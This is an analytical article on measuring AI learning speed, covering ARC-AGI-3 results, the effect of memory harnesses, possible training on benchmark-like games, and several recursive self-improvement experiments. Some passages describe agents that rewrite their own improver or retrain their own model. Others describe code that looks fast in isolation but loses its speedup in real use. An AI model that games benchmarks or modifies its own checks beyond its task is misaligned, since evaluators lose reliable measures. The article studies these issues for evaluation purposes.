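AlexNot, the program-search system by Case and Danger, is a partial exception. It costs 0.0035 cents per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, less than the estimated electricity cost for a human brain. It has no neural network to train, so that figure doesn't omit a large training run, but it does omit the work of the people who wrote its pattern-matchers.

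Evaluators of a self-improving loop should record computation in operations or processor time as well as dollars, and report training separately from solving. These measurements would still show only how much work the system did. ARC Prize distinguishes this from how much experience a system needs, which static puzzles can hardly measure because every solver starts with the same few examples.

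## How reasoning models went from below 1% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3

A player of ARC-AGI-3 gets no instructions. It sees a grid of coloured cells and has to make moves to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of moves it makes on each level with a human baseline, to measure how much experience it needed.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.37%, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. The April version of the paper *ARC-AGI-3* lists slightly different launch scores, with Claude Opus 4.6 ahead at 0.50%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%.

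| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
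| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard harness is a minimal interface that ARC Prize uses for every model. A provider adapter adds the memory features that the model's developer offers. Faisal reports that Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard harness, while Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports 79%. ARC Prize's results page lists 97.72% without naming the harness, but that score is so far above the other two that it almost certainly comes from the adapter.

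The scoring makes the early models look worse than they were. ARC Prize squares each level's efficiency, so a model that finished every level in twice the baseline number of moves would score 25%. ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the median human's moves on a level. A score of 100% is well above an ordinary person's score, since the baseline for each level counts only the people who completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

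### Three errors in the early models

ARC Prize keeps a recording of every game, so people can see how a model failed. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compares the models' reasoning in 160 runs with a correct strategy for each public game. Staff wrote the strategies, and coding agents made the comparisons. A person then checked the findings, which showed three recurring errors.

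The most common failure was to identify what a control did but not what it was for. In a game called cd82, the player has to turn a bucket to the correct side and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By its fourth move, Opus 4.7 had identified the control that turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had observed another control pour paint. It never worked out that it had to use them together, and it scored zero.

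The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 thought ls20, a game about combining keys, was the arcade game Breakout, and wasted its moves testing that idea. Models mistook other games for Tetris, Frogger and Pong. In these cases, prior knowledge slowed learning. Chollet's formula cannot represent this effect because it includes only knowledge that helps.

The third error was to win a level without learning from it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves while working from the theory that a click teleported its character, when the game was actually about pushing and matching shapes. The wrong theory happened to be good enough for that level. Opus treated the win as confirmation and kept clicking on targets in the second level, where the theory no longer worked.

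The two models had different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory, often a wrong one, and stuck to it. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including correct ones, but did not commit to any. In ar25, a game of mirrored movement, it named the mirror effect and then went back to wondering whether it was playing Tetris or Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize describes both as failures of compression, meaning that neither model reduced what it had seen to a short, correct set of rules. (GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the official test, so the analysis of its thinking relies on separate runs that asked it to explain itself.)

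### Astra's notes and moves

GPT-6 Astra did much better at this. ARC Prize looked through its games and found that Astra wrote itself notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. In s5i5, where the player changes the length of coloured bars, one plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 are colours, and the plan lists changes to two bars in order. Another note recorded the grid position of each control. In wa30, Astra kept track of the turn, where its character stood, which way it was facing and whether it was carrying anything.

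ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely. The notes matter because a model on the standard harness can rely on remembering little else. Still, ARC Prize picked the examples, and it hasn't tested how much worse Astra would do without the shorthand.

At its highest reasoning effort, with the adapter, Astra also used fewer moves than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. At that average reduction, a level that takes the median person 40 moves would take Astra about 19.

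ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more moves than people even after they could win, and it still finds this with brute-force methods. To its surprise, leading models tend either to fail a game or, once they understand how it works, to play it about as efficiently as a person usually does. If so, much of the rise from below 1% came from models understanding games they previously couldn't, and a moderate improvement in that ability could have produced a very large rise in the score.

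ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. For tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat, one to predict where the patrols would go, and one to check its predictions against what happened. A player with such tools can try thousands of moves in its own simulation and make only the best one in the game. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these runs as a measure of the model and its tools together.

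### What each harness lets a model remember

A language model's weights stay fixed while it plays. Anything it learns about a game has to be in the material it receives before its next move, and the harness decides what that material is. OpenAI looked into this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. By its account, a turn on the official harness went like this:

1. The harness sends the model the current grid, along with a record of earlier moves and the model's short replies.
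2. The model reasons privately, then writes a reply that ends with a move.
3. The harness carries the reply forward but discards the private reasoning.
4. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest messages.

So the model could see its past actions but not the thinking behind them, unless it had included that thinking in its reply. The prompt does tell the model that its whole reply will carry over. But OpenAI trains its models to think privately and to expect that thinking to remain available, so GPT-5.6 Sol kept working the game out from scratch.

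The 175,000-character cut-off was a second problem. Each grid has 64 rows and 64 columns, so at one character per cell, the limit allows about 42 grids. A model that spent 37 moves on the first level, as Opus 4.7 did in ka59, would begin to lose its earliest observations soon after starting the second.

OpenAI changed two settings. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, compaction, replaced old material with a summary when the record got too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness.

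OpenAI's result casts some doubt on the earlier diagnosis of GPT-5.5. A model that never commits to an idea may learn poorly, or it may keep forgetting its reasons for the idea. Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for Opus 4.7, which struggled in ka59 because it carried a false theory into the next level.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Sol with the 30.2% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports for Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's score is from the public games, while Opus 5's is from the semi-private games, which are harder. On the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score was about three fifths of its public score. If that ratio also held with the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5's score.

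According to The Decoder, Chollet responded that a harness is not allowed if it was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. He considers general settings that every customer can use fair, even if they differ between companies, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses. It had hired researchers to build some for three public games, then tested them on other games. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

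Since September, ARC Prize has published both kinds of result. It keeps the standard harness to give every model the same conditions, and because it thinks a future general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes. Outsiders can also read those notes, but not the reasoning that OpenAI's adapter preserves, so with the adapter they have less chance to check what the model worked out.

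### Whether the model or its memory did the learning

ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on each harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
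| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes these results to the harness. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than on the standard harness at maximum effort. The weights were the same in both runs, so the difference must come from what the model could retain.

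According to TNW, Claude Opus 5 also cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Strands Agents reports that the same model scored 99.95% with its open-source harness. Outside teams can normally run only the public games, so neither result is a fair comparison with Opus 5's official 30.2%. But the results suggest that Opus 5 could learn many of these games if a harness helped it keep track of them.

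On the other hand, the adapter contains no information about the games, and OpenAI developed its memory features for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Memory was also not enough for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 38.3% on the easier public games with the same two features. Astra scored 99.9% on the harder ones. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. TNW itself calls this the like-for-like comparison and considers the jump enormous.

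Both the model and the memory improved the result, and the question of which one "really" learned has no clear answer. The model works out the rules, but it can use them ten moves later only if the harness has kept them. Chollet's definition applies to the whole system that turns experience into skill, which here includes the memory. If a self-improving loop came up with compaction, and compaction helped on many kinds of unfamiliar task, the loop would have produced a faster learner without changing the model's weights. A harness with tips for particular games would not count as a faster learner, because the tips are prior knowledge.

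In the table, the adapter adds more than 60 points even at an effort setting of "none", which is hard to explain. If that setting turns private reasoning off, the adapter has little reasoning to preserve, so the gain would have to come mainly from how it handles the rest of the conversation. ARC Prize did not test the two features separately, so their individual contributions are unknown.

When o3 solved ARC-AGI-1, a higher score required far more spending, but Astra's runs with the adapter got cheaper as its reasoning effort rose. This is probably because each move requires another request to the model, so extra thinking can lower the total cost if it saves enough moves. Astra needed less experience than people but still cost over 20 times as much. The 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $12.78 per game attempted,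 plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Better learning or better preparation

Astra may have learned these games quickly because it is good at learning, or because OpenAI had trained it on many games like them. ARC Prize believes that the models that did well on the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks had a lot of ARC-like material in their training data, and the same could be true of Astra.

It designed ARC-AGI-3 to make this harder. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and the hidden ones deliberately use different mechanics, so memorizing the public games would help little with the official score. But a developer could generate thousands of new games in the same format and train on those. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this domain-specific overfitting and acknowledges that nobody can ensure that developers don't train on the public games.

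There is no direct evidence that OpenAI did either. In its analysis of Astra, ARC Prize reported nothing like the ARC colour names that appeared in Gemini's reasoning. GPT-5.5 plainly hadn't learned the public games, since it mistook one of them for Breakout. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's improvement, according to The Decoder, which suggests targeted data and reinforcement learning as plausible factors. This suggestion is reasonable but speculative.

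Some indirect evidence is consistent with preparation. A Hacker News post quotes Chollet as expecting models to max out the benchmark in about a year, depending on "how much it gets explicitly targeted". They took about six months, which could mean that the benchmark was heavily targeted or that models improved faster than Chollet expected.

Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track of the 2026 competition with 72.56%, Faisal reports. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries as methods designed specifically for the contest. A small team's specialised system can therefore score over 70% without a leading commercial model. This doesn't show how OpenAI achieved its result, but it makes preparation a realistic explanation for at least part of a high score.

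Then there is how unevenly models do across the two benchmarks. Two models with similar scores on the static puzzles can be very far apart on the games:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1% | 5.8% |

Different harnesses could account for some of this, but better memory only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, and tripling Inkling's would bring it to about 8%. If both benchmarks measured one general ability to learn, the models should rank in roughly the same order on each, with roughly similar gaps. Either learning by acting is quite a different ability from learning from examples, or some developers trained their models much more on interactive tasks, or both. Training a model to act as an agent, for instance by using a computer, could improve its ability to learn by acting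 even if its developers weren't targeting ARC-AGI-3.

Astra's results on other tests are mixed. TNW reports that it scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' broad Intelligence Index, the same as the model it replaced, improving on some tests and declining on others, including long-context reasoning. Such indexes mostly measure skill, so these results are limited evidence against general learning. But showing that the ARC-AGI-3 result reflects a general gain would require finding that gain on other unfamiliar tasks, and so far the evidence comes mostly from one family of games.

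Researchers could look for preparation more directly. They could show a model the opening grid of a public game and ask for the rules before it makes a move. If it gets them right much more often than people do, it probably learned them in training. They could also keep the hidden games but change something that practice would have made familiar, such as the grid size or how the controls work. A model that learns each game from scratch should score nearly as well after the change. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, would want this sort of test. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he welcomes the symbolic notes as a real advance but calls their robustness the key question, and he expects plenty of problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

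ARC Prize said at launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was an artificial general intelligence, and repeated this in September, when OpenAI was presenting Astra as the start of the AGI era. Unlike most real tasks, the games have fixed goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

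### What changed from one model to the next

Astra learns while playing a game, but this is not self-improvement because it keeps nothing once the game ends, as with longer reasoning on a static puzzle.

The change between generations is more relevant to the criterion. If each OpenAI release counts as one round, the scores by round on the standard harness were 0.43%, 7.8%, 62.7% and 70.3%. ARC Prize gave every version hidden games and the same limit on moves, and later versions needed fewer moves to win. That is a large gain in skill-acquisition efficiency on this test, even if some of it comes from training on similar games.

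The last step, a rise of 7.6 points, is less certain than the others because it equals only about four of the 55 games. TNW notes that Chollet gave Astra's standard score as 66% in a post, 3 points above the published table, so figures for the same model can differ by almost half the size of that rise. Scores with the adapter have little room left to improve. Six models from three companies now score above 96%, and because ARC Prize caps the credit for beating the human baseline, a model that needed half as many moves as Astra would score about the same. Testing whether the next generation learns faster will require comparing move counts directly or finding harder games.

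The runs also used different amounts of computation. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* puts the cost of GPT-5.5's run at around $10,000. Astra's best run on the standard harness cost $26,098, but its tokens cost two and a half times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, so the difference in cost is a poor measure of how much more computation it used.

Reusing the same games also carries a risk. Like the semi-private puzzles, the semi-private games could leak during tests of commercial models, and GPT-6 Astra alone went through them 12 times. The risk grows with each generation of models. A leak would affect the comparison that matters here, between earlier and later models, because a later model could have trained on the games used to test an earlier one.

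Even a clean comparison would not show that AI had improved itself, because OpenAI's researchers chose the training data, designed the methods and decided what to release. Earlier models presumably gave them a good deal of help, but nothing published shows how much of the gain came from that help. OpenAI could find out by running a swap test, in which an older and a newer model each do the improving, and counting the moves the two resulting models need on games neither has seen.

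## Whether self-improving agents learn unfamiliar tasks faster

Some experiments test self-improvement more directly than comparing successive OpenAI models does, because an AI agent proposes the changes and a fixed rule determines which are kept. Most of these experiments measure only the improved agent's starting score on new tasks, not how fast it learns them.

### Practice on one game, tests on others

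SelfImprove-Bench, the benchmark that includes Sweepmine and Hero, has six games: two that mainly call for planning, two for reasoning and two for exploration. An agent practises one game and revises itself after each task. Xu and colleagues tested three methods of revision on every game, which gives 18 pairs of method and game. Their five levels of test run from tasks the agent has already met to games that need a different ability:

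| Level | What the agent plays | Pairs that improved |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | A practised task, replayed later | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | New instances at the practice difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder instances of the same game | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | Another game that needs the same main ability | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | A game that needs a different main ability | 5 of 8 (HyperAgents only) |

The language model stays frozen in all three methods. ACE keeps a written playbook of advice, which it updates from experience. AHE can also revise the tools and the rest of the harness. HyperAgents has an improver that may edit the agent's whole code repository, including the improver's own code.

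Because the games have different scoring scales, Xu and colleagues report the share of the available headroom that an agent closed:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (reference score − score before)

An agent that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 when the reference score is 1 has closed half of its headroom. These percentages can be misleading. AHE's replay score on a Minecraft task set fell from 0.903 to 0.728, which is a headroom closure of −179% because AHE started with so little headroom. On new instances of the planning games Farm and Combat, the published figures imply that the reference was HyperAgents' own final score, so its 100% on both games was guaranteed.

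The raw scores are more informative. In Combat, a card game against a series of enemies, AHE rose from 0.674 to 1.427 on new instances and HyperAgents from 0.597 to 1.433, while ACE only rose from 0.533 to 0.592. AHE and HyperAgents had each written a program that searches through possible plans for a fight, whereas ACE could only write advice. Such a program is very useful, but it is stored knowledge of how to play, so an agent that has it simply plays better from the start of the next fight.

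Transfer to other games was inconsistent. The HyperAgents agent that had practised Combat scored 1.191 on Farm, where the player runs a farm for profit, slightly better than the 1.179 scored by the HyperAgents agent that had practised Farm. AHE's Combat agent became slightly worse at Farm, falling from 1.105 to 1.087. Some of this inconsistency is probably chance, especially in the two exploration games, where agents are tested on only five new tasks per game.

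The content of the changes may also explain some of it. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the 915 pieces of advice or code that remained at the end of practice. Only 14% of ACE's and 8% of AHE's applied beyond the practised game, compared with 37% of HyperAgents'. Varied practice also mattered. When HyperAgents repeatedly practised a single Combat instance, it scored 0.772 on new instances, little more than half of what it reached after practising on random ones.

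At levels G1 to G4, the agent plays the new tasks without revising itself between them. The benchmark therefore measures whether practice gives an agent a head start on new tasks, and how different those tasks must be before the head start disappears, but not whether the agent would now need less practice to master a new game. Xu and colleagues could measure this with the same games by letting both the original and the improved agent practise Hero, for instance, and comparing their scores after every task.

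### Gains in one ability and losses in another

Practice can also damage abilities the agent already had, as the eight falling replay scores suggest. *RSI-Env* shows the same problem on standard benchmarks, in a loop where the agent may retrain its model as well as rewrite its harness. Each run allows up to ten three-hour rounds.

In twelve of the runs, the agent had no benchmark results to guide it. The agent improved itself in four of these, and a stronger outside model did the improving in the other eight. All twelve runs ended with a lower score than they started with on at least one of four benchmarks. For example, the run meant to improve knowledge raised SimpleQA accuracy but fell from 12.4% to 5.6% on Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks. The best-balanced run, which was meant to improve tool use, gained on three benchmarks and lost two points on SimpleQA.

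Feedback from the target benchmark didn't reliably help. When the agent could request its SimpleQA score during the run, its score fell from 82.0% at the start to 65.6% at the end.

These are all final scores on fixed sets of questions. A self-improving agent that got better at one skill and worse at another could still have become a faster learner. But an evaluator who measured learning speed on only one family of tasks could miss that the agent had become slower at learning others.

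### More progress for the same money

Some agents do work that resembles learning. A research agent, for instance, gets a program and a way to score it, tries a change, looks at the result and tries again. If two versions start from the same program with the same budget, the one that ends with the better program has made more progress per dollar.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* is built on this idea. Its system, AIDE², has an outer agent that rewrites the code of an inner research agent. The study's developers, at the company Weco AI, grade each version as follows:

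1. The inner agent works on a set of tasks in machine learning, algorithm design and harness engineering.
2. On each task it tries changes until it has spent a fixed sum, which covers both its tokens and the cost of running its programs.
3. It submits one program per task, and a grader scores these on data the agent has never seen.
4. If the average beats the best version so far, the new version becomes the one that the outer agent edits next.

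In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and seven passed. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs also produced improvements, but with only two and four accepted rewrites.

The highest of a hundred grades is partly luck, so the four outside benchmarks mentioned earlier are better evidence. The final version matched or beat the production agent on all of them. The most striking result came from weather forecasting, a kind of problem not used to select the agents. Two improved versions found essentially the same effective changes to the forecasting program in each of three attempts, while the original agent and the production agent each came close in at most one. This is only one task, but it was unfamiliar and the versions started from the same program.

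This comes closer to the criterion than the game results do, because the program cannot give an agent a head start. The agents could still differ in how much they learn from each attempt or in how many attempts their budget allows. The original agent put its whole history into every prompt, so its prompts kept growing. The final version read a short summary instead, and on two of the benchmarks its typical prompt was about 50 times smaller. Where cost was the limit, it could make more attempts. In Chollet's terms, it may have used more experience than the original, even though it used computation more efficiently.

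The final version also searches differently. The original always built on its best program so far, so nearly everything it tried could descend from one early idea. The final version maintains several approaches and regularly carries its best program over to a different one, which could well help it get more out of each attempt. A plot of score against number of attempts would separate this benefit from that of cheaper prompts.

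One improvement was unrelated to the grade. On tasks where an agent speeds up pieces of GPU code, the original version produced code 55% of the time that looked fast in isolation but lost its speedup inside a real training program. That rate was 32% for the final version and 39% for the production agent. The developers do not know which of the rewrites caused the improvement, and at least one of the new mechanisms had no effect.

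### More solved puzzles from the same search

SOAR, the program-search system for ARC puzzles, allows a similar comparison, because it makes about the same number of attempts in every round. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, describe one round:

1. For each puzzle, a language model writes 3,000 candidate programs and makes 3,000 revisions, concentrating on the more promising ones.
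2. SOAR turns failures into training examples. A program that gives the wrong grids for its own puzzle is still a correct solution to some puzzle, namely the one whose answers are the grids it produced.
3. The researchers fine-tune the model on a selection of these examples, together with revisions that repaired a faulty program.
4. The retrained model begins the next search.

They ran the loop on 400 training puzzles, then tested the models on 400 others, again with 6,000 attempts per puzzle. The table gives the percentage solved:

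| Model | Untrained | Trained on its own searches | Trained on all five models' searches | After two more rounds on the test puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.3 | 19.9 | 33.0 | 36.3 |
| Qwen 14B | 19.9 | 24.5 | 39.1 | 42.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 25.3 | 28.0 | 41.1 | 44.4 |
| Qwen 72B | 25.6 | 34.6 | 39.8 | 44.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 26.3 | 28.5 | 40.1 | 45.5 |

Training the models on their own searches raised their scores by 2 to 9 points with no increase in search, so SOAR gets more from each attempt. Pooling the searches of all five models produced much larger gains. This may be partly because the pooled data covered more rounds, but the larger gains also mean that much of the improvement did not come from any single model improving itself.

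The models in the last column had also trained on the test puzzles, without their answers, so those puzzles were no longer unfamiliar. The often-quoted 52% comes from a vote among all five of these models, which takes five times as many attempts.

Pourcel and colleagues tested whether the smallest untrained model could catch up by searching for longer. They gave it 12,600 attempts, which took as much computation as one SOAR round, including the fine-tuning and the search that follows it. The retrained model still scored far higher. The untrained model's score had levelled off after about 5,200 attempts, so more search would probably have added little.

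Each model kept improving on the training puzzles over four rounds, gaining between 19 and 27 points in total, but later rounds tended to add less. The programs each model wrote for a given puzzle also became more alike, and Pourcel and colleagues suspect that this loss of variety slowed the gains. They tested SOAR only on ARC, so nobody can tell from these results whether the retrained models had become better at finding rules in general or only at writing programs for coloured grids.

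### Agents that may rewrite the training algorithm

The most direct way to build a faster learner is to improve the algorithm that trains it. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents ten research projects, each with a working training algorithm or, in two cases, a method for merging or shrinking models. An agent had four hours on one GPU to improve the code. The researchers then ran the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours and compared the resulting model with one the original code produced under the same conditions.

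This cleanly tests procedure improvement, a term from the survey on physical AI. A score of 0 corresponds to a model with no knowledge of the task, 0.1 to the original algorithm, and 1 to a perfect result. The 290 attempts averaged 0.166, but 124 of them produced code that scored below 0.1, worse than the original algorithm.

Chi and colleagues had a language model sort the 263 submissions that contained a classifiable change. In 141 of them, just over half, the agent only adjusted how the training ran, such as its length, the learning rate, or which saved copy of the model to keep. These submissions averaged 0.126. The other 122 changed how the model learns, through the objective, the feedback, the update rule or the data, and averaged 0.226.

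Stronger systems made such changes more often, so the gap of 0.1 doesn't measure how much the changes help. The gap also depends heavily on one project, without which the averages are 0.128 and 0.182. That project's original code trained a model on a board puzzle by trial and error, and the model solved 17% of its test boards. Several agents generated large numbers of boards, labelled each step with the best move and trained the model to copy those moves, which raised its score to 100%. That is an excellent solution to the assignment, but it works by supplying the answers for one puzzle, much as a developer can raise a system's skill at a task by adding training data.

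A better objective or update rule could help with many other tasks. Chi and colleagues ran each submission only in the project it was written for, so this remains untested. Their experiment also stops after one round. The agent that writes a better training algorithm is not then trained with it, as a self-improving loop would require.

Giving the agents more time to reason raised the share of submissions that changed the learning itself from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest, and the average score from 0.094 to 0.196. These agents were therefore held back partly by how little they explored, and future agents may differ considerably in how much they explore.

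### Whether the improver gets better

In the eight-day AIDE² run, Weco's production agent did all the rewriting, so the seven improvements say nothing about whether the improver got better.

Xu and colleagues say the five levels of SelfImprove-Bench evaluate, among other things, the effectiveness of the refinement mechanism, or improver. But they define no measure of this, and all their results by level compare one agent with another. The improvers also had little chance to get better, because none of the 915 changes that survived practice altered an improver, although HyperAgents had permission to make such changes.

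A separate experiment on Combat applied HyperAgents' method to an existing harness and explicitly invited the harness to revise its improver. The harness's score rose from 0.751 to 1.326. With the improver frozen, the score reached 1.207, so about four fifths of the gain needed no change to the improver. The remaining fifth is hard to interpret because it comes from one game and the comparison was not a swap test. A variant with a different model, Claude Opus 5.5, revised its improver the most and ended with the lowest score of the three variants, 0.941.

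Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, who introduced the method, have much better evidence. They tested whether an improver that had developed in one field was also better in another:

1. They ran the loop for 100 rounds on two kinds of task: predicting whether a conference accepted a paper, and writing the reward functions used to train a simulated four-legged robot.
2. They took improved agents from these runs and froze their improvers.
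3. They gave each one a new job, which was to produce an agent that grades solutions to mathematics olympiad problems, and allowed it 50 attempts.
4. They gave the original improver the same job and the same number of attempts.

With the same number of attempts, the original improver's median gain over five runs was zero, while the experienced improvers achieved a large gain. In a further comparison, nearly all of the benefit came from the improver and very little from the task-solving code transferred with it. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to combining a swap test with an unfamiliar task.

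It is less clear how unfamiliar the task was. The starting agent scored zero at grading because its answers were in the wrong format, not because the underlying model couldn't grade. It had failed at paper review for the same reason. An improver that had learned to fix the format of paper verdicts would have a large advantage in fixing the format of grades, and both tasks involve judging a piece of writing. The experiment would be more convincing if the starting agent already gave valid answers, or if the new task were less like paper review, such as controlling a robot arm. The 50 attempts may also have taken different amounts of computation.

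Zhang and colleagues also ran the loop with its improver frozen from the start. On the robot tasks, the agents practised writing reward functions for walking, and the researchers then tested them on getting the robot's body as high off the ground as possible. The full loop scored 0.372 and the frozen one 0.213. It helped that the full loop's agents nearly always found a way to make the robot jump, which works better than the more obvious solution of standing tall. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

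In a swap test, the AIDE² developers used the version from step 47 as the outer agent and compared it with the production agent in the same role. Each agent made three runs of 50 steps, starting from the same inner agent. The average final grades were almost identical, at 0.780 and 0.782. The newer agent got near its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the production agent, which would be a large gain in speed if more runs confirmed it. The developers call the result inconclusive because each agent had only three runs and the results varied a lot between them. They say more runs would be prohibitively expensive.

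In *RSI-Env*, the updated system takes over as the improver. In the knowledge run, the original system rewrote its harness, which raised SimpleQA accuracy from 82% to 85%. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and trained its own model on them, which raised accuracy to 88%. Both gains were three percentage points, and the original system never attempted the second step.

The same experiment suggests that a more capable system is not necessarily a better improver. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are far stronger than the 27-billion-parameter model they were trying to improve, yet they did not consistently do better than the small model did by itself. This may be partly due to a difference in effort. In the runs without benchmark feedback, Sol stopped after little more than an hour, although it had 30, while the small model worked for 25 to 29 hours.

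Strong models can be good at improving other systems. In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 up to $500 per benchmark to improve a weaker model and its harness. The weaker model's score rose from 32% to 98% on AIME and from 18% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Meng and colleagues write that whether the improved systems would in turn be better at research "remains to be evaluated".

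### Whether agents profit from their own experience

All of this leaves out how much an agent learns while doing a new job. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures this by giving a system a series of related problems with a hidden pattern it can discover as it goes.

In one series, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for some products and dollars for others. The system can look things up at most 15 times per question and gets a higher reward for using fewer look-ups, so it should do better as it learns the database. Halfway through, someone reorganises the database, which makes part of what the system has learned wrong. Other series involve forecasting sales, playing poker and working in an unfamiliar body of code.

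Each system does every problem twice, once with access to its earlier experience and once without. The difference between the two scores is the gain from experience. Asawa and colleagues divide this gain by the system's headroom, the room for improvement it had without experience, as Xu and colleagues do. General knowledge helps in both conditions, so the method largely cancels out its effect.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with only a full record of its past work, gained 25.4%. GPT-5.4 gained 8.6% with ACE, which had improved on new instances of all six games in SelfImprove-Bench. The same model gained 20.1% when it just kept its full history, at less than a third of the cost. Xu and colleagues had compared ACE with its own starting version rather than with an agent that kept its full history, so their results could not have shown this difference.

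Learning curves varied widely between tasks. In sales forecasting, the best system improved by the third problem and stayed ahead of the same system without memory. In poker, the coding series and a series of medical studies, the curves with and without memory were almost the same. A common failure was adopting a wrong hypothesis early and keeping it despite feedback, as Opus 4.7 did in the ARC-AGI-3 game ka59.

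More capable models did not always learn better. When given their full history, Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4% and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.2%, a difference well outside the margins of error. This is a small piece of evidence for Chollet's distinction between having skill and acquiring it.

All the models date from spring 2026 or earlier. Later models did far better on ARC-AGI-3, so they may also benefit much more from experience.

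### What the experiments have measured

| Experiment | What may change | What stays equal | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfImprove-Bench | Prompts, notes, harness, sometimes the improver | Language model, test tasks | Starting score on new tasks |
| RSI-Env | Model and harness | Time allowance, test settings | Starting score on other benchmarks |
| AIDE² | The research agent's code | Starting program, limits on each run | Progress within a budget |
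| SOAR | The model's weights | Number of search attempts | Puzzles solved for the same search |
| AI4AI-Bench | The training code | Starting model, hardware, training budget | Result of one round of training |
| Hyperagents | The task agent and the improver | Number of attempts by each improver | Gain on a new kind of task |
| Continual Learning Bench | Memory within one series | Model, problems | Gain from experience for a single version |

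Researchers test transfer fairly often. Xu and colleagues compare their benchmark with 13 other evaluations and report that six of them test harder or different tasks. Their comparison does not cover learning speed.

Each experiment in the table meets part of the criterion. SOAR and AIDE² compare versions of one system from different rounds, and Continual Learning Bench plots how a system improves as it gains experience on an unfamiliar job. None plots these curves for successive versions of a system. Running Continual Learning Bench on each saved version from a self-improvement loop would fill this gap.

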